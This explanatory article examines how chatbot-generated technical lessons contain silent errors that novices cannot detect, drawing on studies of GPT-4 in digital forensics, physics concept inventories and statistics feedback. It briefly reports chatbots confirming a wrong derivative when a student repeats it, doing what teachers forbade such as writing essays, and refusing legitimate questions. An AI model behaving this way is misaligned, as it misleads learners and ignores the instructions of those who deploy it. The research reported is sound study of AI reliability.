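# Reliability of chatbot-generated guidance for learners in technical fields: errors novices cannot detect and how to test for them

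## When is a chatbot's mistake dangerous to a learner?

A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a conversational AI system that its maker offers for any subject and that nobody has built or checked for one particular course. People use these chatbots to learn technical skills, such as how to write a loop in Python, choose a resistor or read the raw contents of a disk. Much of the guidance they get is right, but some is wrong, and learners are often poorly equipped to tell the difference.

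According to OpenAI's *New ways to learn math and science in ChatGPT* (2026), 140 million people use ChatGPT each week to understand concepts in mathematics and science. In the United States alone, messages about classwork and homework peak at more than 460 million a week during the school year and stay above 180 million a week in summer, according to OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026). The company also estimates that people of all ages test themselves in up to 70 million conversations a week. In 63% of those, the learner has the chatbot check an answer, so learners use it to assess their work as well as to explain the material. These figures are OpenAI's own, and the company cautions that they describe how people use ChatGPT, not what they learned.

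Surveys from outside the company show a similar pattern. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time British undergraduates in all subjects. In that poll, 95% used AI in some form, and 61% had asked it to explain concepts while they prepared assessed work. Fear of false results was still one of the most common reasons for holding back from using AI, but fewer students gave it than a year earlier. *Domain expertise still wanted* (Stack Overflow, 2026) reports a survey of almost 900 users of the programming question-and-answer site, designed in partnership with OpenAI. It found that 64% of developers use AI to learn, up from 44% in 2025 and 37% in 2024. Early-career developers turned to AI as their first step more often (36%) than experienced ones (29%).

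### How a wrong answer comes out fluent

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. To answer a question, it calculates how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. Grammar and spelling follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, so the model learns them very well. A particular date or number may occur in that text only once or never, and the model has no pattern from which to work it out. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares this with sorting photographs of pets. A program can learn to separate cats from dogs, but no amount of training will let it determine a pet's birthday from a photograph. If it has to give a birthday anyway, it will give a plausible date.

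The result is a hallucination, a false statement that a language model presents as fact and words as well as a true one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved that this first stage of training pushes models towards such statements even when the training text contains no errors. Developers train the model further to reduce hallucinations, and most chatbots can now search the web or run code before they answer. These measures help, though a model can misread the page it finds. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026), in *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, describe the tools as moving the problem of checking rather than removing it.

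### A small lesson and its parts

Suppose a learner asks a chatbot how to convert 20 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit. The chatbot replies with a worked example, which is a problem with its full step-by-step solution for the learner to study. It multiplies 20 by 9/5 to get 36, then adds 32 to get 68.

The short lesson makes four checkable claims, which are statements that someone can mark right or wrong individually. They are that the multiplier is 9/5, that 20 times 9/5 is 36, that the number to add is 32, and that the total is 68. Marking them requires a reference answer, which is a correct answer from a source other than the chatbot, such as a specification, a trusted tool or an expert. A printed conversion table would be enough for this lesson. Asking the same chatbot again doesn't provide a reference answer, and Sharpton and colleagues warn that a model asked to verify its own citations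 will confidently confirm invented ones.

A novice is a learner, of any age or general ability, who does not yet know enough about a field to judge an answer in it. An electrician with thirty years in the trade is a novice on the first day of a Python course.

### Errors that show themselves and errors that stay silent

If the chatbot writes the temperature conversion as a line of Python and leaves out a closing bracket, the program does not run, and an error message points to the problem. The learner loses a few minutes but does not form a false belief about temperature.

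If a chatbot converts Celsius to Fahrenheit with `celsius * 9 / 5 + 30`, when the last number should be 32, the program still runs. For 20 degrees it prints 66, a believable temperature for a room. No error message appears, so the learner copies the line and remembers 30. This is a silent error, one that causes no visible failure when the learner follows the guidance. A current chatbot is unlikely to get such a common formula wrong, but the mistake is a natural one because "double it and add 30" is a familiar rule of thumb for travellers. A wrong byte in a lesson on raw disk data can go unnoticed in the same way.

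Researchers who study faulty code run into the same divide. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, analysed 86,726 samples of model-written code in C, C++, Java and Rust, every one of which had either failed to compile or failed while running. They deliberately left out programs that ran and printed the wrong thing. Compilers and crashes produce explicit messages, they explain, whereas a wrong output is wrong only in relation to what the program should have done, and somebody has to know that. For a research team this is a matter of convenience. For a novice it is the whole difficulty. (Most of the models in the study are small or old by now, so the distinction carries over to today's chatbots better than any rate would.)

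Whether a learner notices an error also depends on what they try. Of those samples, 34,057 compiled but then failed during unit tests, which are automatic checks that run a program on prepared inputs. A learner who tries only one input may never try the one that causes the crash. Nogueira and colleagues also found that the code often lacked basic checks on its input, a fault that can go unnoticed as long as conditions stay normal.

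The danger also depends on what the user knows. DAPLab's *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026), from a laboratory at Columbia University, includes code that runs without errors but gives wrong output because its logic is flawed. In another of its examples, a user drags one task below another in a to-do list and the list ends up in the wrong order. This mistake produces no error message either, but any user can see it because they know which order to expect. Few people learning about sampling rates or disk partitions know so clearly what the result should be.

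In many subjects, learners can't test a chatbot's guidance by running it. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examined all 2,389 pieces of feedback that GPT-4, a model from 2023, wrote for 70 statistics students after a mock exam in Munich. About 7% of the feedback contained an error, even though the teaching platform had given the model the instructors' solutions. In ten cases, the feedback rejected a correct answer of 0.3021 euros and gave the right one as 30 cents, which most students would recognise as the same amount. In thirty others, it treated a yes-or-no variable for whether a household has children as a count of children, and explained the statistics accordingly. Eight more confused ordered categories with unordered ones. Explanations with these conceptual errors sound right, and Herklotz and colleagues worry that they "silently"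 introduce wrong concepts.

The researchers sorted the errors by their own judgement of what a first-year student would spot, and did not test whether students spotted them. They also concede that an unsure student might believe the chatbot's statement about the 30 cents, so an error that is obvious to one reader may go unnoticed by another. In the end-of-course survey, 93% of respondents called the feedback useful despite its mistakes, so learners' satisfaction is evidently a poor way to detect them.

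### Three conditions for harm

A chatbot's mistake harms a learner when the learner does not notice it and it matters in later work. If either condition is missing, the mistake does little damage.

Herklotz and colleagues suggest that a student who confidently spots an error and spends extra time on the question could come away with firmer knowledge. Many unnoticed errors do no harm. Someone who thinks that converting Celsius to Fahrenheit involves adding 30, rather than 32, will be two degrees off, which hardly matters when deciding whether to take a coat. The same mistake can be dangerous if that person later sets the low-temperature alarm, in Fahrenheit, on a vaccine refrigerator that should stay above 2 degrees Celsius. The alarm should sound at 35.6 degrees Fahrenheit but will sound at 33.6, when the air inside is less than one Celsius degree above freezing.

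Novices differ most from everyone else in their ability to notice mistakes. In Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), Tiffany Li, whose team planted errors in a statistics chatbot, says some participants saw no need to check an answer unless it conflicted with what they already knew. Someone who knows little will find few such conflicts. Li adds that confident wording makes a chatbot seem competent, which encourages trust. Drawing on earlier work, *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches* (2026) raises the concern that novice programming students may accept code or explanations without understanding whether they are correct, and acquire misconceptions and a false sense of competence.

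The third condition is the hardest to judge in advance, since the learner does not know what the later work will be and the chatbot has no information about it. A teacher who has planned the course can predict that work better.

### Why a benchmark score covers only the first condition

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A benchmark score depends on the questions, the model and the marking scheme. Because no learner reads the answers and nobody goes on to use them, the score doesn't measure who would notice the errors or what the consequences would be. Harm requires a wrong answer, a learner who doesn't notice it, and consequences from using it, so estimating harm means combining the benchmark score with measurements of the other two.

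A chatbot's accuracy score may not show how often it will mislead a learner. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, OpenAI's older model o4-mini got 24% right and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22%. But o4-mini got 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%, while the newer model got 26% wrong and declined 52%. A learner who put those questions to o4-mini would receive nearly three times as many false answers. An "I don't know" is disappointing, but it doesn't give the learner a false belief. Kalai and colleagues found that the vast majority of popular benchmarks mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for declining, which rewards guessing. They propose that each question state the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, guessing raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be right.

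A better benchmark score is still good for learners, because fewer wrong answers mean fewer chances of harm. When Sharpton and colleagues ran 24 research prompts through six models in June 2026, they found errors infrequent. But they also argue that mistakes become harder to notice as models grow more fluent. If they are right, errors could become rarer but harder for learners to detect, and the benchmark score would reflect only the drop in errors.

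Kalai and colleagues accept that the harm an error does depends on its setting. Inventing an expansion for an acronym does less harm than giving a false figure for a lift's capacity, and they rank overstating that capacity as worse than small mistakes in helping students study. That ranking is hard to dispute for a single answer. But learners intend to reuse what they are taught, so a small mistake does little harm only if their later work can tolerate it.

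### What a learner takes away

A professional programmer who asks a chatbot for a Celsius-to-Fahrenheit converter wants a program that works. The programmer can easily test it by checking that 0 gives 32 and 100 gives 212. If the program passes, the programmer can ignore the chatbot's explanation.

A learner who asks a chatbot for a program to convert between Celsius and Fahrenheit wants the explanation that comes with the code. The program is an exercise and will soon be deleted, but the learner will apply their understanding of the conversion to new cases, with no chatbot present and often no expected output to compare against. A chatbot could write correct code but explain that the 32 is there because Fahrenheit degrees are larger than Celsius degrees. They are smaller, and the 32 is there because water freezes at 32 on the Fahrenheit scale. The code would still pass every test, so the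 reply would serve a professional who only needed a working program, but it would leave the learner with a false idea.

Sharpton and colleagues advise life scientists to match the effort of checking to whether anybody can verify the output, whether the user has the expertise to recognise an error, and what an error would cost. They give code the most favourable risk profile because people can test it, but testing the code doesn't check the chatbot's explanation of it. They allow light spot-checks for low-stakes output within the user's own expertise, and require outside validation for anything beyond it, however reasonable it looks. Novices lack that expertise by definition, so this otherwise good advice never lets them rely on spot-checks alone.

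Many people are probably both kinds of user in the same afternoon, since 64% of developers in the Stack Overflow survey learn with AI. Only 1% of respondents used AI alone, and 58% used technical documentation alongside it, which Stack Overflow interprets as a way of validating AI's answers. That may be true, but the figures only record which resources people used, and someone can consult both without comparing them.

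A false belief can also make later checking less reliable. Some of Li's participants tested new answers against what they already knew. A learner who does this after wrongly memorising 30 will be reassured by another answer that gives 30 and suspicious of one that gives 32.

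## What did experts find when GPT-4 taught digital forensics?

Digital forensics is the recovery and examination of data from computers, phones and networks, usually as evidence. Much of it depends on byte-level detail, meaning the exact value, position or order of bytes that a file format, disk structure or network protocol requires. An examiner who misreads one byte can overlook a file or an attack, so teaching the subject is a hard test for a chatbot.

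Scanlon, Breitinger and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT for Digital Forensic Investigation*, tested GPT-4, then the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, on several kinds of forensic work, including teaching. The model, whose training text ended in September 2021, is long out of date, but the study is still useful because it gives the exact values in some of the wrong answers, which anyone can compare with the official standards.

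The five researchers checked facts where they could and otherwise relied on their own experience of forensics, programming and teaching. They chose experiments to show the technology's strengths, limits and dangers. That is a reasonable way to find out what can go wrong, but it can't establish what share of GPT-4's forensics lessons contained a mistake. Other researchers have since built forensic benchmarks for newer models, such as DFIR-Metric, which *SecLog-Bench* (2026) cites. No learners took part in the study, so where the researchers write that a learner might struggle, they are judging as teachers. They also point out that unreviewed blogs have similar problems, but they did not measure whether GPT-4 was better or worse than a blog.

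### Sound introductions and weaker exercises

The researchers tested GPT-4 as a teacher by taking learning objectives from real courses and asking questions that would help a student reach them. At the introductory level, they asked what digital forensics is, whether it has a common process model and which sub-disciplines it has. The answers were generally correct. GPT-4 described a process in five phases (identification, preservation, collection, analysis and reporting) and listed seven sub-disciplines. It also gave a good summary of why examiners keep a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has handled a piece of evidence. It was worse at identifying the sources of these ideas. It could not name the process model's author, and when the researchers asked for literature, it gave incorrect authors and references.

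GPT-4 also did well at explaining Wireshark, a program that captures and decodes network traffic, and tshark, its command-line version. The tshark commands GPT-4 gave were correct, and the researchers found the conversation more engaging than a manual.

Practical exercises went less well. GPT-4 recommended public competitions that require a lot of experience, while the scenarios it wrote itself were basic and had only three or four steps, which left little for intermediate learners. When the researchers asked for more detail on one scenario, recovering a file from a FAT32-formatted disk, the replies were detailed but hard to understand. They also contained occasional errors, including a wrong byte in a hexdump (a printout of raw data).

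Scanlon and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 worked best as a refresher for people who already knew something about the field. They found its answers less reliable the more specialised the scenario, and suspect that the small size of the forensic community left the model with little text to learn from. That fits the earlier explanation of why rare facts are hard for a language model, but rarity is probably not the only cause, because some of the facts GPT-4 got wrong appear in public standards that many manuals repeat.

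### Invented tools and missing folders

The researchers asked GPT-4 how to find out whether a particular user had run a file on a Windows 10 computer. It first suggested reasonable artefacts (traces that a system keeps of what happened on it), including the Windows security log and the prefetch files that Windows writes to help programs start faster. The researchers then asked three times in a row whether they should consider anything else, and the list grew each time. Amcache and Shimcache, which also record programs on the computer, appeared only at the second repeat. A learner who stopped after the first answer would have had a list with no false entries and no sign that anything was missing.

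The last reply included links to tools, some of which led to error pages. GPT-4 attributed two of the tools, SuperFetch Parser and ShimDBExtractor, to Eric Zimmerman, a developer of forensic software, but neither is on his GitHub page. The invented names sound plausible because Zimmerman does publish tools with similar purposes, such as PECmd for prefetch files and AppCompatCacheParser for the Shimcache.

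A wrong folder path is more dangerous than a dead link, which at least shows learners that something is wrong, even if they assume the developer has withdrawn the tool. The researchers asked GPT-4 where cloud storage programs such as Google Drive and Dropbox keep their settings and databases. Some of the paths it gave were right, while others resembled the real ones but did not exist. A beginner who found no folder at one of these paths could conclude that the suspect had never installed the program and report that there was no evidence, when the evidence was in a folder with a slightly different name.

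### A search pattern that failed its own test

Examiners often search a disk for all text that fits a pattern, such as card numbers or email addresses. They describe the pattern with a regular expression, a short formula in which `[A-Z]` matches any one capital letter and `[0-9]{4}` matches four digits in a row.

GPT-4 wrote a regular expression for credit card numbers that did not allow for spaces. Such an expression finds 4111111111111111 but misses 4111 1111 1111 1111, which is how the number would look on a card. The answer still looked thorough, because it explained each part of the expression, covered the starting digits of different card companies, and warned that the expression did not verify the checksum, a calculation that catches mistyped numbers. When the researchers asked for test examples, GPT-4 supplied numbers that were supposed to match, but they contained spaces, so the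 expression missed them.

GPT-4's expression for finding email addresses also failed to match GPT-4's own examples. It accepted only capital letters in the last part of an address, so it missed test@example.com. (Many search tools have a setting that ignores capitalization, which would remove the fault.) GPT-4 had added a caveat that the expression worked for most common addresses but might miss some. This would have led a learner to expect trouble with unusual addresses, when the expression was failing on ordinary ones.

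Other requests went well. GPT-4 wrote a working expression for British car registration plates and another for a policy number format the researchers had made up, which was AB, AF or AZ followed by three to five digits, a hyphen and three to five more digits. The policy number request contained every fact the answer needed, and all three of GPT-4's test examples for it matched.

A learner can discover that a test string doesn't match just by running the test, which takes no expertise. A learner who skips the test and goes straight to searching a disk will get an empty list and no error message, the same result as from a disk with no card numbers on it. Test strings from the same chatbot help only if they happen to expose the fault. If GPT-4 had also left the spaces out of its examples, the test would have passed, and the expression would still have missed every card number typed with spaces.

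### How to read one byte

Understanding the error in the FAT32 exercise requires some background on how bytes store numbers. A byte consists of eight bits, each 0 or 1. From right to left, the bits are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128, and programmers number them from 0 to 7. The byte's value is the sum of the values of the bits that are 1, so it can range from 0 to 255.

Eight bits are tedious to write out, so programmers use hexadecimal, which has sixteen digits: 0 to 9, then A to F for 10 to 15. Two digits are enough for one byte, and the prefix 0x shows that a number is hexadecimal. The left digit counts sixteens and the right digit counts ones, so 0x20 is 2 × 16 + 0, which is 32, and 0x4C is 4 × 16 + 12, which is 76.

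An offset is a position given as the number of bytes from the start. The first byte is at offset 0, so the byte at offset 0x0B (11 in decimal) is the twelfth.

FAT32 is a way of organising files on a disk and is common on memory cards and USB sticks. Each folder is a table, and each entry in the table is 32 bytes long. The first eleven bytes hold a short version of the file's name, with eight characters for the name itself and three for the extension. The twelfth byte, at offset 0x0B, holds the file's attributes. For an ordinary file with the name NOTES.TXT, the entry would begin like this:

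`4E 4F 54 45 53 20 20 20 54 58 54 20`

The byte 4E is the code for N, 4F is the code for O, and so on. The value 20 appears four times. The first three times, it is the code for a space and pads the name to eight characters. The fourth, at offset 0x0B, does not represent a space. A reader can tell the two meanings apart only by counting positions.

### What was wrong with 0x4C

Each bit of the attribute byte is a flag that is either on (1) or off (0). This is how the flags compare in an ordinary file's 0x20 and in the 0x4C that GPT-4 put in its hexdump:

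| Bit | Value | Meaning when on | In 0x20 | In 0x4C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0x01 | Read-only | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0x02 | Hidden | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0x04 | System file | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0x08 | Volume label (the disk's name) | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0x10 | Folder | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0x20 | Archive (changed since last backup) | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0x40 | Reserved, should be 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0x80 | Reserved, should be 0 | 0 | 0 |

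The byte 0x20 has only the archive flag on. The operating system switches this flag on when a program creates or changes a file, so backup software can find the files to copy. A newly saved document therefore normally has the attribute byte 0x20.

Scanlon and colleagues call the byte 0x4C invalid, citing Microsoft's FAT32 specification of 2000. Under that specification, the top two bits (7 and 6) are reserved, and software should set them to 0 when it creates a file. But 0x4C is the sum of 0x40, 0x08 and 0x04, and the 0x40 sets bit 6 to 1.

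The second fault concerns the volume-label flag. Microsoft's *The early history of Windows file attributes* (2018) traces the flag to MS-DOS 2.0, which let users name a disk. The disk's header had no room for the name, so Microsoft stored it as an extra entry in the top folder and used the flag to mark that entry as a label rather than a file. Windows 95 later reused the flag for entries that hold long file names. Microsoft's developers chose it after much experimentation because most low-level disk utilities ignored entries that carried it.

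If someone wrote 0x4C into the entry for NOTES.TXT, those utilities would ignore the file too. Linux, for example, skips entries with the volume-label flag when it lists a folder, unless the whole byte is 0x0F, which marks a long name. NOTES.TXT would vanish from the listing, although its contents would still be on the disk. Clearing only the reserved bit would not restore it to the listing, because the resulting value, 0x0C, still has the volume-label flag on.

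### Why a learner might never notice

Under Microsoft's specification, software should also never read or change the reserved bits once a file exists. Software that follows this rule won't report an error about bit 6, the bit that makes 0x4C invalid, because it never reads that bit.

The exercise doesn't depend on the attribute byte either. To recover a file from a FAT32 disk, a learner needs to know where its contents start and how long it is, which are recorded further along the entry, at offsets 0x14, 0x1A and 0x1C. If those bytes are right, the learner recovers the file and has good reason to think the whole hexdump was correct, including the 0x4C. The 0x4C is therefore a silent error, like the 30 in the temperature formula.

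A learner would see the effect of the volume-label flag only by writing the byte to a disk, and even then could easily misread it. The file would be missing from the listing, which is what a learner expects in a lesson about recovering lost files.

An experienced examiner might spot the mistake at a glance. Many programs for viewing raw data also show the bytes as text in a side column, where 0x20 appears as a blank and 0x4C as the letter L, so the name would appear to end in TXTL. A few lines of code that check the top two bits would also catch it. A novice may never have seen another directory entry to compare this one with.

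A novice who learned 0x4C from this exercise might later write a script that identifies ordinary files by that value. On a healthy disk the script will find nothing, and the novice may conclude that the disk is empty.

### One packet and a hundred wrong answers

The FAT32 byte error came from a single reply. In another experiment, the researchers asked the same question many times, which shows whether an error recurs.

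The question concerned Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. TLS sends data in units called records, and the first byte of each record gives its type. *Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS) Heartbeat Extension* (Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams, 2012) introduced one type, the heartbeat, so that one computer can check that another is still there. The first computer sends arbitrary data and states its length, and the second must send back an exact copy. If the stated length is too large, the receiver must discard the message.

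Some widely used software left out that last check. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent thousands, and receive whatever was next to them in the server's memory. This flaw, called Heartbleed, became public in 2014.

GPT-4 could explain Heartbleed in detail and describe how to detect it. The researchers then gave it a single malformed heartbeat request. At first it reported only basic information, such as addresses and ports. When they asked it to interpret the packet as TLS, it listed the TLS fields, but the record type differed between attempts. So they asked it 100 times for just the record type.

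The reference answer is easy to find in *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Parameters* (2005), the official list of such codes, which the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) still updates. Its short table of record types lists heartbeat as number 24, which is 0x18 in hexadecimal (1 × 16 + 8 = 24).

| Record type | IANA's number | Hexadecimal | GPT-4's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change cipher spec | 20 | 0x14 | 80 |
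| Alert | 21 | 0x15 | 1 |
| Handshake | 22 | 0x16 | 19 |
| Application data | 23 | 0x17 | 0 |
| Heartbeat (correct) | 24 | 0x18 | 0 |

All 100 answers were wrong, but the test used only one packet and one way of asking, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 would have misread every packet. The researchers found that GPT-4 had extracted the right field and then misinterpreted it. Every type it named is real, so a learner who only checked that the answer was on IANA's list would have accepted all 100.

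Because GPT-4 got the packet type wrong, it also missed the Heartbleed attack, which it could explain well. That good explanation would give a learner reason to trust its packet analysis too. Wireshark identifies and analyses such packets by itself, and GPT-4 had taught Wireshark competently, so a learner would have done better to follow its instructions for using Wireshark than to ask it to analyse the packet.

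### Why a majority vote fails here

Someone who knows that a chatbot's answers vary might ask the same question several times and trust the most common answer. With enough replies, this usually works if the chatbot is more likely to give the right answer than any other single answer. In the packet test, however, 80 of the 100 replies gave 0x14, and none gave the correct answer, 0x18.

If most replies are wrong, asking more times and taking the majority answer makes a wrong result more likely. Suppose that each reply has an 80% chance of giving the wrong type, 0x14, independently of the others. With three replies, the chance that all three give 0x14 is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, and the chance that exactly two do is 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 38%, so the majority answer is wrong about 90% of the time. That rises to 94% with five replies and 99% with eleven.

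Asking the same question repeatedly can still reveal that something is wrong. Under the same assumption, about two thirds of learners who asked five times would see at least two different types and know that some of the replies were false, though they might then settle on 0x14 or 0x16, both of which are wrong. The other third would get the same wrong type all five times and would probably trust it more than they had after the first reply. Checking IANA's table would have settled the question, but a learner has to know that the table exists.

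## How often are current chatbots wrong on technical material, and why?

GPT-4 misread one network packet 100 times out of 100, yet it explained the attack behind that packet well. Averaging the two results would have hidden this difference. Error rates for newer chatbots range from a fraction of one percent to more than two thirds. Much of that spread arises because some researchers counted one-letter answers, while others counted paragraphs of feedback, whole conversations or complete investigations.

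### Three questions wrong every time

In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) also asked each question 100 times, but they tested physics and used a newer model, GPT-5.1, which then powered ChatGPT. They took 20 mechanics questions from the Force Concept Inventory and 26 questions from the Conceptual Survey of Electricity and Magnetism, two long-established multiple-choice tests. The model received each question as a screenshot and could reply only with a letter from A to E.

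The chatbot chose the correct option in 1,525 of 2,000 trials (76%) in mechanics and 1,485 of 2,600 (57%) in electricity and magnetism. Random guessing among the five options would score about 20%.

Few individual questions had scores near those averages. GPT-5.1 answered fourteen of the twenty mechanics questions correctly in at least 98 of 100 trials. It always got three wrong, and on two of those it chose the same wrong letter each time. The other three averaged 44%. In electricity and magnetism, eleven questions had a perfect score, two had a score of zero, and the other thirteen averaged 30%. For the questions that the model always got wrong, asking again would not help a learner get the right answer.

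These figures probably overstate how often ChatGPT would mislead a student who typed in the same questions. A model that writes out its working can build each step on the one before, but ChatGPT was only allowed to answer with one letter. That limit also left no explanation to mark, so nobody can tell whether ChatGPT used correct physics to reach its correct answers.

### What a model does with a drawing

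Both of those tests have circulated for decades, so their questions may have been in the models' training data. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using a 21-question test of relative motion that nobody had yet put online. Around the end of 2025, they gave each question 30 times to each of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, again as screenshots. This time the models had to describe the picture, work through the physics and then choose an answer. The researchers assessed all 1,890 replies, including those with the right answer.

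Gemini 3 Flash scored 97%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and GPT-5.2 73%, compared with 62% for 267 first-year physics students. Flash outscored Pro despite being smaller and cheaper, so price is a poor guide to which chatbot will teach physics correctly.

GPT-5.2 was at a disadvantage because its reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before it replies, was off. The researchers wanted every model to have the same temperature (a setting that controls how much chance enters each choice of word), and OpenAI allowed them to fix it only with reasoning off. When Tufino and colleagues turned reasoning on, GPT-5.2's score rose to about 85%. Deutsch and Oca also fixed the temperature and don't mention reasoning, so GPT-5.1 may well have run without it too.

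Reasoning helped most on questions where the difficulty was the physics. With reasoning, GPT-5.2's score on a question about a pendulum in free fall rose from 60% to 100%. Reasoning made almost no difference on a question in which Alice travels along a river in a boat while a drone flies straight across. The student has to say whether the drone's speed relative to Alice is greater than its speed relative to a man on a bridge. It is greater, whatever the numbers. If the drone flies at 4 metres per second and the boat moves at 3, the drone's speed relative to Alice is √(4² + 3²) = 5 metres per second.

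About 84% of the students got this right. GPT-5.2 got it wrong in all 30 trials, answering each time that the result depended on the speeds. It had misread the drone's path in the drawing as slanted along the river, and its physics was correct for a slanted path. More reasoning couldn't help, because it misread the drawing before it started reasoning. Circuit diagrams and screenshots of disk editors might also be misread, though neither study tested those.

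Wording could lower accuracy as much as a drawing could. The English translation of another question used "comoving", a word that also has a specialised meaning in relativity, and GPT-5.2 chose the wrong answer 97% of the time. When the researchers replaced the word with "attached", the model answered correctly 80% of the time.

Some right answers came with wrong explanations. On a question about water in a sliding container, Gemini 3 Flash misdescribed the picture in 23 of 30 replies but still chose the right option every time, because the misreading affected only an option it had no reason to pick. In one reply to a related question, GPT-5.2 concluded that the water surface was steeper than the slope, which is impossible, and then picked the correct option because of a second mistake about the picture. Both answers would get full marks on a benchmark, but a student who read the explanations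 would learn something false.

### Right answers and faulty lessons

*Beyond Final Answers* (Gupta, Reddig and colleagues, 2025) compared the accuracy of chatbots' final answers and explanations in college algebra. It tested five OpenAI models, the newest being o1-preview from 2024, so the exact rates are dated. The models first attempted 110 problems from an existing tutoring program, and 85.5% of their final answers were correct. Then people playing students asked each model to tutor them through 30 problems without giving away the answer. Two reviewers read all 150 dialogues and failed any that contained a mistake.

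Of those dialogues, 88.6% reached the right final answer, but on average the reviewers found only 56.6% correct throughout. At least 46 dialogues must therefore have contained an error but still ended with the right answer. In some, the tutor miscalculated a step. In others, it told the student that a correct step was wrong or refused to accept a correct answer. The reviewers still rated about 90% of the dialogues as good teaching, with clear explanations and encouraging feedback.

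The two reviewers agreed closely overall, but they differed over o1-preview. One passed 22 of its 30 dialogues and the other passed 15.

Long lessons contain errors more often than short answers because they make more claims. Suppose a lesson makes ten checkable claims, each with a 94.5% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are right is 0.945^10, or about 57%, so about 43% of such lessons would contain at least one error. Assuming independence is a simplification, because one early mistake often causes several later ones.

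### Errors in real courses

The 7% error rate in the statistics feedback from Munich is for a smaller unit, one comment on one exam answer. Herklotz and colleagues found that GPT-4's feedback had no errors on 13 of the 38 exam tasks but more than 30 on each of two others.

GPT-4's most common error was to keep using an old table after the exam had introduced a new one. This happened in 34 comments on a task about quartiles, the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of a data set. In another 14 comments, it showed one formula for the chi-squared statistic, a measure of how strongly two variables are related, but explained the method for a different formula, though both methods are valid. In a question about owners of cats and dogs, it mentioned birds and fish.

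The errors also mainly affected the students who most needed help. The published counts imply that about 11% of comments on wrong answers contained an error, compared with under 3% of comments on correct answers. That makes sense, because wrong answers need more explanation.

A more recent collection of classroom conversations covers many subjects. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *EduWild*, gathered 900 conversations that people held with 35 chatbots set up by college teachers, mostly for their students. They looked for 29 kinds of failure. One of these, incorrect content, covers false, invented or miscalculated information and wrong marking of a student's answer, and it appeared in 91 conversations, or 10.1%. In their example, a student asks for the derivative of x³, and the chatbot replies 3x and confirms it when the student repeats it. (The answer is 3x².)

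In other factual failures, the chatbot left out something the teacher required, contradicted itself, ignored the course material, strayed off the subject or refused a legitimate question. Each of these occurred in 10% of conversations or fewer. Another factual failure, doing something the teacher had forbidden, occurred in 16.6% of conversations and was more common than false content. An example is writing a student's essay, which is a failure to follow instructions even if the essay contains no false statements.

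A typical conversation contained about four chatbot replies. If errors fell on replies at random, the 10.1% of conversations with errors would correspond to roughly 3% of replies, which is lower than the 7% found for comments. At the end of the study, most of the 35 chatbots ran on Claude models, nearly all of them Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the conversations go back to February 2025, so some probably came from older models.

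The 10.1% figure is a weak guide to technical subjects, since only four of the 35 chatbots taught science, technology, engineering or mathematics. It also depends on GPT-5.6-Sol, which marked most of the conversations. The model's marks agreed closely with those of two researchers on a sample of 45 conversations, but at a rate of one in ten, only four or five of those would contain incorrect content. A judging model can also miss a false byte value for the same reasons the tutor produced it.

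### Forensics and machine code

Newer models do much better at forensics than GPT-4 did with the packet it was given. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) had eleven models investigate 25 security incidents and answer 229 questions about them. The models could run forensic programs, including tshark, on a Linux computer. Averaged across incidents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 82% of the questions correctly, GPT-5 81% and GPT-4o 58%.

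Complete investigations were much rarer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every question correctly in 8 of the 25 incidents, and GPT-5 did so in 5. Incidents had about nine questions each, so a model with an independent 82% chance of answering each question correctly would get only about four incidents entirely right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got twice that many because its errors clustered in the harder incidents. In the one hard case that required searching a copy of a computer's memory, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 5 of 15 questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 4.

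The kind of failure changed too. GPT-4o abandoned 26% of the questions and gave a wrong answer to 19%. GPT-5 abandoned fewer than 1% and gave a wrong answer to 15%. A user of GPT-5 would therefore see fewer wrong answers in total, but about three quarters of its failures arrived as an answer, against two fifths of GPT-4o's. (The remaining failures came from models that ran out of turns.)

A model can grasp the general idea of machine code much better than the details. *BINMETRIC* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and older or smaller models on compiled programs, which consist of bytes that a processor can execute. GPT-4 identified what kind of algorithm a piece of code contained 84% of the time. The models also had to write short programs in assembly language, which spells out the processor's instructions one by one. Only 11% of GPT-4's programs were valid enough to become an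 executable file, and only 1% did what they were supposed to do. GPT-4 could not run its code and correct it. That version of GPT-4 dates from June 2023, so the 1% figure is out of date, but the gap between 84% and 1% resembles a learner's experience with a chatbot that explains a file format well and gets the offsets wrong.

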